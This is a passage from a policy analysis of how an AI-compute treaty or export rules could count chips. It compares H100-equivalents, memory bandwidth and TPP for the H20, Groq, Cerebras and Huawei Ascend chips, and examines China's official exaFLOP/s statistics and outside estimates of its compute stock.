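
### Limiting totals or limiting the best chips

The main argument for limiting totals is that buyers can make up for weaker chips by adding more of them. Under a per-chip limit of 13,200 TPP, a country could still import 100,000 chips rated at 13,000 each, with a combined TPP equal to that of about 82,000 H100s. If the extra cost is around 50%, as IFP estimated for training on H200s instead of B300s, a government with a strong enough reason would probably pay it. The argument is stronger for inference, because many groups of chips can run separate copies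 of a model with little communication between them.

The main argument for limiting the best chips instead of the total is that it is much easier to enforce. An exporter can tell whether a chip needs a license by looking up its rating. To enforce a total, someone has to know what the buyer already owns, what other exporters are shipping and which old chips have stopped working. That is why the Diffusion Rule needed certificates from buyers and notices to BIS, and why the 2026 rule makes operators investigate who owns their customers. A per-chip limit also doesn't affect ordinary buyers of weaker chips.

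A 50% penalty for replacing good chips with many weaker ones would slow down a large project but probably not stop it. The penalty could be far higher with chips much weaker than the H200, especially if they have poor links or the country lacks the electricity to run them. A limit on the best chips might then be enough to prevent the largest training runs.

For a treaty between states that declare their stocks, a limit on totals seems the better starting point, since the parties would have to build the accounting system anyway. But a limit on total TPP would make the best chips more attractive. A state at its limit could replace a million A100s with 92,000 B300s without changing its total, and the chips' maximum power would fall from 400 megawatts to about 130. The smaller number of faster chips would also be easier to connect for a large training run. To prevent that, the parties would also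 need to limit either the best chips or how many of them a state could connect.

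## Chips built for inference: the H20, Groq and Cerebras

A million H20s add as much TPP to a national total as 150,000 H100s. But a million H20s can do more than a million H100s for some of the work of running a language model, because their memory is slightly faster.

### Deriving the roofline model

The roofline model, used above to compare Countries A and B, gives the exact conditions. Suppose a job takes W operations and has to read Q bytes from memory. A chip with a peak rate P needs at least W/P seconds for the arithmetic, and with a memory bandwidth M it needs at least Q/M seconds for the reading. Chips do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time. Dividing W by that time gives the highest possible speed,

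W / max(W/P, Q/M) = min(P, M × I),

where I = W/Q is the number of operations per byte. The two limits are equal when I = P/M. In FP16 this happens at 295 operations per byte for the H100 and at 37 for the H20. Below that point memory limits the chip, and above it arithmetic does.

Generating text for one user falls far below both points. For each new token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads from memory. At that ratio, an H100 can use only about 0.3% of its rated arithmetic speed.

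Reading a prompt (prefill) differs from writing a response (decoding) because all the prompt's tokens are known from the start. The chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens allows about 1,000 operations per byte. Training allows even more because it uses large batches.

Operators can raise the number for decoding by serving many users in one batch. The chip then fetches each parameter once and computes the next token for everyone. If the texts are short, 37 users are enough to keep an H20's arithmetic units fully busy, while an H100 needs 295. But each text then gets a smaller share of the memory bandwidth and appears more slowly, as *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) points out.

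Batching helps less with long texts. For each new token, the chip has to read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 0.54 GB after about 4,000 tokens. After 128,000 tokens it takes up 17.2 GB, more than the parameters do. Since every user has a separate cache, the number of operations per byte can't rise above about 30 at 4,000 tokens, however many users share the chip.

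The balance also depends on the model's design. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for any one token. An H20 serving a large batch must still read nearly all 46.7 billion from memory, so it would need about 134 users instead of 37 to reach its arithmetic limit.

### What one H20 is worth

When memory bandwidth limits both chips, one H20 is worth 4.0/3.35 = 1.19 H100s, the ratio of their bandwidths in TB/s. When arithmetic limits both, it is worth 148/989.5 = 0.15 H100s, the ratio of their FP16 rates in TFLOP/s. The two chips are equally fast on workloads that perform about 44 operations per byte moved from memory.

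The next table applies this to Llama 3 8B, which fits on either chip with 16-bit parameters. The speeds are upper limits for one chip, in tokens per second. They account for reading the parameters and caches and for arithmetic on the parameters, but not for the smaller amount of arithmetic on the caches.

| Work | H100 | H20 | One H20 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for 1 user with 4,096 tokens so far | 203 | 242 | 1.19 |
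| Writing for 100 users with 4,096 tokens each | 4,810 | 5,740 | 1.19 |
| Writing for 256 users with 500 tokens each | 26,200 | 9,250 | 0.35 |
| Reading prompts | 61,800 | 9,250 | 0.15 |

Even for the same model, the H20's value varies by a factor of eight, so a conversion table that gives it a single value will be wrong for most of this work. IFP wrote in April 2025 that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, a figure it took from SemiAnalysis. That matches the first two rows but not the third, which is also inference. In December 2025, IFP called the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20, although the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

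Measurements agree with the general pattern. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, compared H20s with H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but slower links. They published the cost per token for three models, along with the hourly rental price of each chip. Dividing price by cost gives relative speeds. One H20 comes out at about 0.95 H800s for generating text and 0.11 for training, with almost the same result for all three models. (Taken literally, the published costs would mean that an H800 writes about a thousand tokens an hour, so the unit is probably wrong, but an error that affects both chips equally cancels out.)

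Both values are below the theoretical 1.19 and 0.15. In training, the H20 may fall short because more chips must be connected to do the same work. Yan and colleagues found that five H20s could not match one H800 and attributed this partly to poor scaling. But by the chips' ratings, it takes 6.7 H20s to equal one H800, so five should fall short even with perfect scaling.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, compared a set of six H20s with a set of two H800s that cost about the same. On math problems that required long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game in which the model repeatedly had to read a growing history of moves, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. If speed scales with the number of chips, one H20 was worth between 0.42 and 0.68 H800s on the math problems and as little as 0.18 on the game. These times cover whole tasks, including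 prompt reading and waiting for the game to respond, so they don't isolate the effect of memory speed.

### How the H20 came under license

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where the 2023 rule's limits on performance density become stricter. If its die is the same size as the H100's (814 mm²), its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required advance notice. NVIDIA could therefore sell it to China without a license. The H20 also kept the H100's link speed of 900 GB/s, because the 2023 rule no longer restricted link speed for data-center chips.

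IFP reported that by April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. That order equaled about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic performance but about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. IFP wanted the government to stop the shipments and proposed two longer-term rules. One would restrict any data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that was already controlled as a separate component. The other would add memory bandwidth to the export thresholds, which would be easier to update.

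IFP also argued that the order probably broke an existing rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. The rule defines a supercomputer partly as a system with at least 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. IFP calculated that 2,700 H20s would reach that level, using the chip's rate of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, the shortened format. At the ordinary FP32 rate of 44 trillion, reaching it would take about 4,500 chips.

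On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. This changed which figures mattered for the H20, but the wording is much less precise than the TPP formula because it gives no rule for combining the two bandwidths. A designer couldn't tell whether a chip with 90% of each would need a license. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge to cover unsold H20s and its commitments to buy parts for more.

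The government reversed the policy within months. In July 2025, NVIDIA said the government had assured it of licenses, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20. IFP thinks they did this to promote domestic chips.

In November 2026 the United States still allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies, but NVIDIA had stopped shipping them, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. NVIDIA gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter, but did not disclose how much came from each chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. A declaration would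 need a rule for such chips, which are not in use but could be in data centers a few weeks later.

### Where memory bandwidth fails as a unit

Adding up memory bandwidth would value the H20 fairly for writing long texts, but it gives absurd results for chips that hold the model in SRAM, a small, very fast memory built into the processor. Groq, a US company that designs inference chips, uses only SRAM, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processors also hold models in it. The H20 and H100 hold the model in DRAM, which is slower but holds much more.

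*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a Groq chip at 188 trillion operations per second, with 0.23 GB of memory and 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It lists the Cerebras CS-3, a system built around one wafer, at 125,000 trillion operations per second, with 44 GB and 21,000 TB/s. The table converts these values into H100 equivalents.

| Unit | One H20 | One Groq chip | One CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
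| Chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense FP16 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 126 |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.55 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 | 24 | 6,300 |

Groq's chip has a widely reported INT8 rate of 750 trillion operations per second, four times its 16-bit rate, so it would count as 0.38 of an H100 in either 8-bit operations or TPP. The Cerebras CS-3's rating may include operations that the chip skips because they involve zeros, in which case its arithmetic value of 126 is too high.

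A Groq chip counts as 24 H100s in bandwidth but has less than a third of a percent of an H100's memory. The 70 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. Holding them takes two H100s, four CS-3s or 609 Groq chips. Golden and colleagues give a range of 2 to 576 accelerators for this model. The upper figure is presumably for Groq, with the parameters stored in slightly less space. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need 13 H100s or about 4,350 Groq chips, and more to leave room for caches.

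Country A's 300,000 GPUs have 1,335 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A state could match this with only 16,700 Groq chips, though those chips together would hold less data than 48 H100s and have the FP16 speed of about 3,200 H100s. Buying them would be a cheap way to inflate a baseline. States could guard against this by declaring memory capacity alongside bandwidth, which would make the mismatch visible.

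Leaving out SRAM creates the opposite problem. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 limit, which covers only DRAM, a Groq chip counts as zero. The Groq chip would also be below that rule's TPP limit, though the CS-3 would be far over it. Counting all SRAM doesn't solve this either, because ordinary GPUs also have SRAM caches much faster than their main memory. Golden and colleagues count whichever memory holds the model while it runs. That works well for research, but in a treaty it would make a chip's counted value depend on how its owner uses it.

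Under the roofline model, arithmetic appears to be the better unit for Groq. The chip's bandwidth and arithmetic limits meet at 2.4 operations per byte, so three users are enough to keep its arithmetic fully busy, and with more users some of its bandwidth goes unused. One Groq chip is worth 24 H100s up to that point, but only one H100 at about 56 operations per byte. Although the H20 and the Groq chip are both sold for inference, bandwidth gives a sensible value for much of the H20's work and almost none of Groq's.

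### Measured speeds

Golden and colleagues tested eight kinds of hardware: NVIDIA's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300, the CS-3, SambaNova's SN-40, Groq's chip, Google's TPUv5e and the first generation of Intel's Gaudi. They ran Llama models and individual mathematical operations, and measured power where they could. They had physical access to one CS-3 and to a rack of 72 Groq chips, but used the companies' online services for some models.

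With Llama 3.1 8B and few users, the CS-3 took 22.89% of the H100's time per token, Groq took 30.03% and the SN-40 took 48.61%. So the CS-3 was about 4.4 times as fast as the H100 and Groq about 3.3 times. These gains are far smaller than the difference in memory bandwidth. Holding this model in 16 bits takes at least 70 Groq chips, which together have 209 times the bandwidth of a server with eight H100s. The Groq and SN-40 results came from online services, so the number of chips behind them is unclear.

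Communication and waiting probably account for most of the missing speed, since a model spread over hundreds of chips has to pass its results from chip to chip. Golden and colleagues modeled this for Llama 3.1 70B with 128,000 tokens of text. Groq was among the best options for combining speed with low energy use in decoding when they ignored communication, but not when they included it. The CS-3 also lost its lead as batches grew, and the H100, MI300, SN-40 and TPUv5e became better choices.

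The paper's modeling is less reliable for arithmetic than for memory. The paper lists a 16-bit rate for Groq next to 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which is twice the H100's dense FP16 rate. This makes Groq's peak look like about a tenth of the H100's, when in dense 16-bit arithmetic it is about a fifth.

Declaring measured speeds instead of ratings would avoid some of these problems, but the result would depend on software. With its software optimizations switched off, the H100 took up to 2.14 times as long per token. A state that wanted a low value for its chips could therefore run the test with poor software. Good software may also not exist yet. Getting one Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq chips took about a year and a half of work with the company, and variants of the model still failed.

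The power measurements also complicate the cross-check on declared stocks. NVIDIA's GPUs drew about 50% to 60% of their maximum power during decoding, so a site that mostly generates text might appear to have half as many chips as it really does. The CS-3 drew full power when decoding and 80% when idle, compared with 20% for an idle H100. An inspector who sees a high, steady power draw at a Cerebras site therefore learns little about whether anyone is using it.

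### Newer chips

Chipmakers keep adding designs that differ in their balance of arithmetic and memory. Patel and Singh list Google's Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and Amazon's Trainium3, both released in late 2025. Startups such as Etched and d-Matrix are developing chips specifically for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. NVIDIA has announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, with nearly the opposite balance to the H20. It is widely reported to combine fast four-bit arithmetic with 128 GB of cheaper, slower memory.

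A state could install one kind of chip to read prompts and another to write answers. A declaration that totals only arithmetic speed or only memory bandwidth would then undercount one of the two kinds. A weighted index, which combines several ratings into one number, could reduce the error, but its weights would be fixed while the mix of arithmetic and bandwidth that AI work requires keeps changing.

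### Should a declaration count inference capacity?

Even a treaty that only aims to prevent the largest training runs has reason to count inference capacity, because developers now also train models through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developers' software adjusts the parameters to favor what worked. Generating the attempts is inference. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a run on 72 H800s in which 40 of the chips generated text and 32 trained the model. Gao and colleagues found that on a set of programming tasks, generation took 54% of the time and training took 23%. Most of the rest went to setting up the simulated computers on which the model worked, which require ordinary processors that no declaration of AI chips would list.

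Yan and colleagues compared three groups of chips that cost roughly the same to rent, using them for reinforcement learning on math problems.

| Chips | FP16 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 H800s | 31.7 petaFLOP/s | 107 TB/s |
| 88 H20s | 13.0 petaFLOP/s | 352 TB/s |
| 24 H800s and 24 H20s | 27.3 petaFLOP/s | 176 TB/s |

The mixed group comes second in both units, but it finished the work 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the others. The H20s generated text while the H800s trained, so each type did the work that suited it. A total in one unit can't show this, and neither can two separate totals unless someone also considers how well the chips complement each other.

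The two types of chip can also be in different places. *StreamRL* (2025) describes an experiment in which H800s in one data center trained a model while 32 rented H20s in another generated its attempts. Throughput per dollar of hardware was 23% to 31% higher than with only the H800s. The sites needed to exchange large amounts of data only when the H20s received updated parameters, and these transfers took less than 2% of the time even for a model with 72 billion parameters.

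That weakens the case for allowing isolated groups of chips for inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example capped a group's connection to the outside at 1 GB/s. At that speed, the group could receive an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters in 70 seconds, then generate attempts for reinforcement learning and send back the text. At 10 MB/s, each update would take about two hours. The bureau's example capped traffic in at least one direction, so a treaty would have to specify that the cap covers incoming data.

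A state with more inference capacity can also run more AI agents or let each one reason for longer. IFP argues that this could decide who leads in AI if agents do more of the research themselves. Memory bandwidth is only a rough guide to how many agents a state can run. Gao and colleagues found that agents' tasks at Alibaba tended to involve either fewer than five exchanges with their environment or more than ten. In tasks with many exchanges, agents spent more time reading their growing histories, and arithmetic speed mattered more for that work.

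One reasonable argument against limiting inference is that most people who use AI are using inference, so a cap on it would restrict ordinary business much more directly than a cap on training. States could still declare their inference capacity without limiting it, which would at least let others notice rapid growth.

Exempting inference chips from the declaration would be riskier, because many of them can also train models. IFP found that Tencent's public code for Hunyuan-Large, a large language model, mentions H20s for training. The instructions cover only fine-tuning, however, which adjusts a model after its main training. IFP estimates that the full training run would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months. A company with 100,000 H20s could in principle do the same work in about a week, if it could connect them well enough.

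## China's exaFLOPS statistics and Huawei's Ascend chips

China already publishes a national total much like a declaration. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning the rated speed of its AI chips, in exaFLOP/s. The National Bureau of Statistics' *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) puts this capacity at 2,185 exaFLOP/s in FP16 at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. That equals about 2.2 million H100s at their dense FP16 rating.

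### How the ministry counts

Early national totals covered much more than AI chips. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), put the country's total at 135 exaFLOP/s, counting ordinary servers but not PCs or phones. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a goal of more than 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, with 35% from intelligent computing and the rest from general-purpose machines and supercomputers. The plan's main targets also covered storage and network delays, but not the chips' memory bandwidth.

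According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the ministry converts every type of processor to its theoretical peak in FP32, the 32-bit format. The paper also says that operators report every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. Li, Liu and their colleagues work for KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that promotes its own unit, so they have an interest in pointing out the official unit's weaknesses.

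If inspectors visit a tenth of the rooms, they have a 10% chance of visiting any one room with a false report, and a 65% chance of visiting at least one of ten such rooms. The meters help catch operators who claim chips they don't have, because an empty room draws little power, but they are less useful for finding hidden chips.

Li and colleagues also write that the conversion covers capacity that is planned or under construction, so it is unclear how much of the 2,185 exaFLOP/s was running. A treaty declaration would have to list working chips separately, since no one can check a planned data center with a meter.

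Two new standards cover how to measure computing power. YD/T 6693-2026, a telecommunications industry standard in force since June 2026, sets indicators for the computing capability of mixed hardware. GB/T 47514-2026, a national standard in force since November 1, 2026, covers methods of metering computing power. The "T" marks both as recommended, not mandatory. Li and colleagues describe the national standard inconsistently. Their comparison table lists it as using FP32 peaks with no correction for how chips run, but their reference list says it includes methods for measuring chips at run time.

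Their description of the official total as FP32 also conflicts with the ministry's recent FP16 figures, most likely because the format changed.

### From 90 to 748 exaFLOP/s in three months

The table shows the official totals for intelligent computing, along with the number of H100s each would equal if it were in dense FP16.

| Date | exaFLOP/s | H100s, if in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 91,000 |
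| March 2025 | 748 | 756,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 796,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The 2024 total comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), and the two early 2025 totals come from the Digital China Summit (2025) and Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the year-end figure, which the National Data Administration published and labeled as FP16. The March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

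China can't have added 658 exaFLOP/s in the first quarter of 2025. An H100 is rated at 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, so the increase would equal 9.8 million H100s, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of that year. Even if the increase were measured in FP16, it would take 4.4 million H20s, and Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 1.5 million in total.

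The Digital China Summit's report describes the 748 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing as 35% of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about 2,140 exaFLOP/s. But the total at the end of 2024 was 280, of which 190 was not intelligent computing, so the 35% share probably came from the old series. If the other 190 had barely changed, a 35% share would put intelligent computing at about 102 exaFLOP/s in the old unit, and the figure in the new unit would be 7.3 times as large.

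A switch from FP32 to FP16 could easily produce that jump. NVIDIA's chips do FP16 arithmetic in fast matrix circuits that ordinary FP32 arithmetic doesn't use, so the ratings differ by more than the factor of two that halving the length of the numbers would suggest. The A100 is rated at 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16, a factor of 16. For the H20 the factor is only 3.4. The declared total for a stock with equal numbers of the two would grow 7.2-fold. China's real mix is more complicated, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a jump of this size is plausible.

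Other figures fit this explanation. According to Gu, the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing at 725 exaFLOP/s in 2024, the year for which the ministry reported 90. They forecast growth of 43% for 2025. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives a similar forecast in its headline. That forecast would make no sense if the total had already grown almost ninefold by June. The June 2026 figure and the official growth rate imply a total of 789 a year earlier, so the 788 of June 2025 must have been in FP16 too.

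The ministry doesn't seem to have announced a switch, so this is an inference. It may also have started counting more data centers at the same time. Either way, most of the increase came from a change in the statistics. Under a treaty that limited growth to 10% a year, a 7.3-fold change of unit would use up about 21 years of permitted growth even if no chips were added.

The same thing could happen with FP8. The Henan report quotes the AI company DeepSeek as saying it tailored a version of FP8 to the next generation of Chinese chips. If the ministry moved to 8-bit ratings, its total could rise to almost 4,400 exaFLOP/s.

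Changing the format also changes how countries compare. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 in FP16 but 0.66 in ordinary FP32, so the old unit, FP32, favored countries with many H20s. Specifying FP16 still leaves it unclear whether operators report dense or sparse ratings.

### Ratings of the Ascend chips

China's total also includes Huawei's Ascend chips, whose ratings are less certain than NVIDIA's. Li and colleagues found that Huawei publishes specifications for cards and servers but not for the 910B chip, so they rely on third-party estimates, which come partly from taking the chip apart. The table gives those estimates for the 910B, widely reported values for the 910C, and the figures Huawei announced in September 2025 for a successor, the 950DT.

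| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | about 400 | about 800 (INT8) | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s |
| 910C | about 750 | about 1,500 (INT8) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s |
| 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s |

(Rates are in trillions of operations per second. The 910B's 8-bit rate and the 950DT's FP16 rate assume the usual doubling between 16 and 8 bits.)

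Even the name "910B" is too vague for a conversion table. Huawei's software distinguishes four versions, 910b1 to 910b4, and widely reported FP16 ratings for the 910B range from roughly 300 to 400 teraFLOP/s. A state with a million of these chips could use published ratings to justify declaring anything from roughly 300 to 400 exaFLOP/s.

The 910C is essentially two 910B-type dies in one package, so it has double the 910B's memory and bandwidth. But the connection between its dies is much slower than in NVIDIA's two-die chips. Huawei's engineers put it at 540 GB/s, compared with 10 TB/s in the B300. Software therefore tends to treat the dies as separate devices, so an inspector who queried a server for its AI processor count might get twice the number of packages.

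The 950DT is newer than the 910C but would count as less in 8-bit H100-equivalents (0.51 against 0.76). One reason is that the 910C's count, like the A100's, is based on an INT8 speed that a lab training in FP8 can't use. Such a lab has to run the 910C in 16 bits, so the 950DT is a third faster for it. The 950DT also has over twice the interconnect bandwidth, and Huawei rates it at 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, which the 910C doesn't support. A state that replaced each 910C with a 950DT would report a smaller total but probably train better models.

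### CloudMatrix 384

In a 2026 podcast quoted by ChinaTalk, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang asked why China couldn't just connect four or ten times as many chips, since energy there is "free". Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes roughly this approach, joining 384 910C chips with optical links so that they can work almost like one very large server. NVIDIA's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell packages.

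| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense FP16 | 288 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Total interconnect bandwidth | about 300 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 2.3 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |

The power figures are widely reported outside estimates, and the other totals for CloudMatrix multiply the ratings of a 910C by 384.

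In a conventional cluster, fast links connect only the chips within each server, often eight. CloudMatrix extends such links to all 384 of its chips, so developers can spread a model over many more chips before communication becomes the main bottleneck.

Using more chips for the same work still adds some communication time, as ChinaTalk argued about Huaweiopolis, but the penalty is easier to see in power use. CloudMatrix uses about 2.4 times as much power per FP16 operation as the NVIDIA rack. At 700 watts each, the 910Cs would need about 270 kilowatts, which leaves around half of the system's power for the links, ordinary processors and other equipment. For a country with plenty of electricity but limited access to the best chips, the extra power use may be a reasonable trade.

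H100-equivalents can't show any of this, because a CloudMatrix counts as about 290 H100e and so do 384 910Cs in 48 unconnected servers. China's official statistics do include a rough indicator of concentration. Gao reports that the country had 42 clusters of ten thousand or more chips at the end of 2025. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that pretraining large general-purpose models takes clusters of that size, while smaller centers suit inference and models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer.

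If each of the 42 clusters had exactly 10,000 chips as fast as a 910B, they would total 168 exaFLOP/s, or 11% of the official figure for that date. With H100s, they would reach 26%. These are lower bounds, since some clusters are presumably much larger, but they suggest that a national total is a poor guide to the capacity available for one big training run. A declaration could include the number and size of such clusters alongside the total.

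### When the software is worse than the chip

A chip reaches its rated speed only if software keeps its arithmetic units busy. Programmers must write and tune small programs for each common operation, plan how data moves through the chip's memories, and overlap calculation with communication. They have been doing this for NVIDIA's chips since the late 2000s. Huawei's software is younger and has fewer outside users, so developers are more likely to find operations that run slowly or not at all.

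Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful arithmetic. If an Ascend chip has utilization u₁ and an H100 has u₂ on the same job, multiplying the Ascend's rated value in H100s by u₁/u₂ gives its delivered value.

Most of the published utilization measurements come from the companies. In 2025 Huawei's researchers reported over 50% utilization for a conventional 135-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 Ascend chips, and 30% for a much larger model on about 6,000 chips. The larger model activates only some of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilization harder to achieve. Meta had reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. If an H100 runs at 40% utilization, a 910C rated at 0.76 H100s would deliver the equivalent of 0.95 H100s at 50% utilization and 0.57 at 30%. This range is only a rough guide, because the models differ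 and each company had reason to publish its successes.

ChinaTalk is far more pessimistic. It writes that the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training, although the 910C's FP16 rating is five times as high. For that to be true, the 910C's utilization would have to be less than a fifth of the H20's. If an H20 reached 50%, the 910C would be below 10%. ChinaTalk gives no measurement to support this, and it is hard to reconcile with even the worse of Huawei's results. There is some evidence of serious problems, though. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and went back to NVIDIA's for training. (Even a careful attempt to value the 910B can be very uncertain, and Li and colleagues' calibrated and datasheet-based values for it differ by about 31%.)

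There is therefore a case for discounting the Ascend chips in a treaty, but the discount would become outdated if their software improved. Huawei's researchers said that utilization on the larger model had been 18.9% before they optimized their software, so the same chips went on to do almost 60% more useful work. Suppose a state declared a million 910Cs at a discounted value of 0.4 H100e each. If better software later brought them up to their rated 0.76, the state's real capacity would grow by 360,000 H100e without any change an inspector could see.

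A discount would also give the state a reason to hide its progress and keep the improved software for its own labs. The rating is probably the safer choice for limits meant to last years, even though it overstates what the chips can do today. Rivals who want to know how far ahead they are now would still need an estimate of utilization.

### Outside estimates of China's stock

*No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* uses two methods to estimate China's compute at about 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. The supply-side estimate, about 2.7 million, adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how many chips are needed to support AI use by people in China and users of Chinese services.

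| Step | Main assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running inference at any moment | Estimates for each type of use | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 55% of them are busy | 431,000 |
| Chips dedicated to training | Each is in use for 2,336 hours a year | 128,000 |
| Minimum stock | Sum of the previous two rows | 558,000 |
| Total stock | 20% of the whole fleet is in use | 2.8 million |

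ChinaTalk's largest estimate for inference is 50,000 H100e, for business customers. It assumes that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI as American ones, and bases part of the American figure on OpenAI's statements about its biggest customers. It considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 possible. It is least confident about surveillance, military and industrial uses, which it puts at 45,000. For training, it starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, adds 50% because it suspects underreporting, and scales the result up to cover the other labs.

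The last step matters most, and it appears to contain a mistake. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, but it divides the minimum stock by this share, even though that stock already includes idle chips. Only 237,000 H100e are busy with inference at any moment, and training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 34,000 H100e on average. Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20% gives a total stock of 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's result.

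ChinaTalk's range for this share is 10% to 30%, which would give 0.9 to 2.7 million. The demand-side estimate therefore agrees with the supply-side one only if a tenth of the fleet is in use. That may be too low for big technology companies. Li and colleagues cite a study of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba in which 68% were allocated to jobs, rising to 93% with better scheduling, although an allocated chip isn't always busy. But CAICT's 2025 report says that usage varies widely between AI computing centers and that those led by local governments in particular need to deliver more value.

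The other estimates in the next table count chips or their reported ratings.

| Estimate | H100e | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Official total, March 2026 | 1.9 million | Capacity in China, by FP16 rating |
| Epoch AI | about 2 million | Chips sold since 2022 that ended up in China |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | 2.7 million | Also includes rented Western computing power |

Epoch AI's figure is 10% of its world total of about 20 million. The three figures differ less than they appear to, because a declaration based on where chips are located would leave out computing power rented abroad. Smuggled chips may explain some of the remaining gap, since their owners have little reason to report them.

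Recent growth in the official total is harder to explain. It rose by 595 exaFLOP/s in the first half of 2026, the equivalent of about 790,000 910Cs. ChinaTalk expects Huawei to make 300,000 to 600,000 910Cs in the whole year, and puts China's total output of AI chips at roughly a million. It also says much of Huawei's production still depends on dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made before export controls tightened. So either Chinese companies installed many chips bought earlier or abroad, or output is higher than ChinaTalk thinks, or the official total includes capacity that isn't running yet. An inventory by chip model would settle the question.

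### Reasons to report high or low

Local governments have good reasons to report high figures. China Daily (2026) reports that Guizhou Province passed 150 exaFLOP/s in 2025, nearly triple its 2024 total, and aims for 190 in 2026. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, reached more than 125 exaFLOP/s and hopes to become the computing valley of the world. Hohhot spends 128 million yuan a year to support the industry and advertises its first place in a national green computing ranking. By these figures, Guizhou and Hohhot each have more AI computing power than the ministry reported for all of China at the end of 2024.

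National policy encourages this competition. The 2023 action plan set targets in exaFLOP/s and called for a regularly published index of computing power. It also required officials to scrutinize new projects in regions where data centers were less than half full, which gives those regions a reason to exaggerate how much of their capacity is in use.

AI companies may prefer to report low figures. ChinaTalk adjusted DeepSeek's reported training time upward because it thinks Chinese labs want to appear efficient and to make export controls seem less necessary. A national total could therefore combine exaggerated reports from cities with understated ones from labs, and it would be hard to tell which error was larger.

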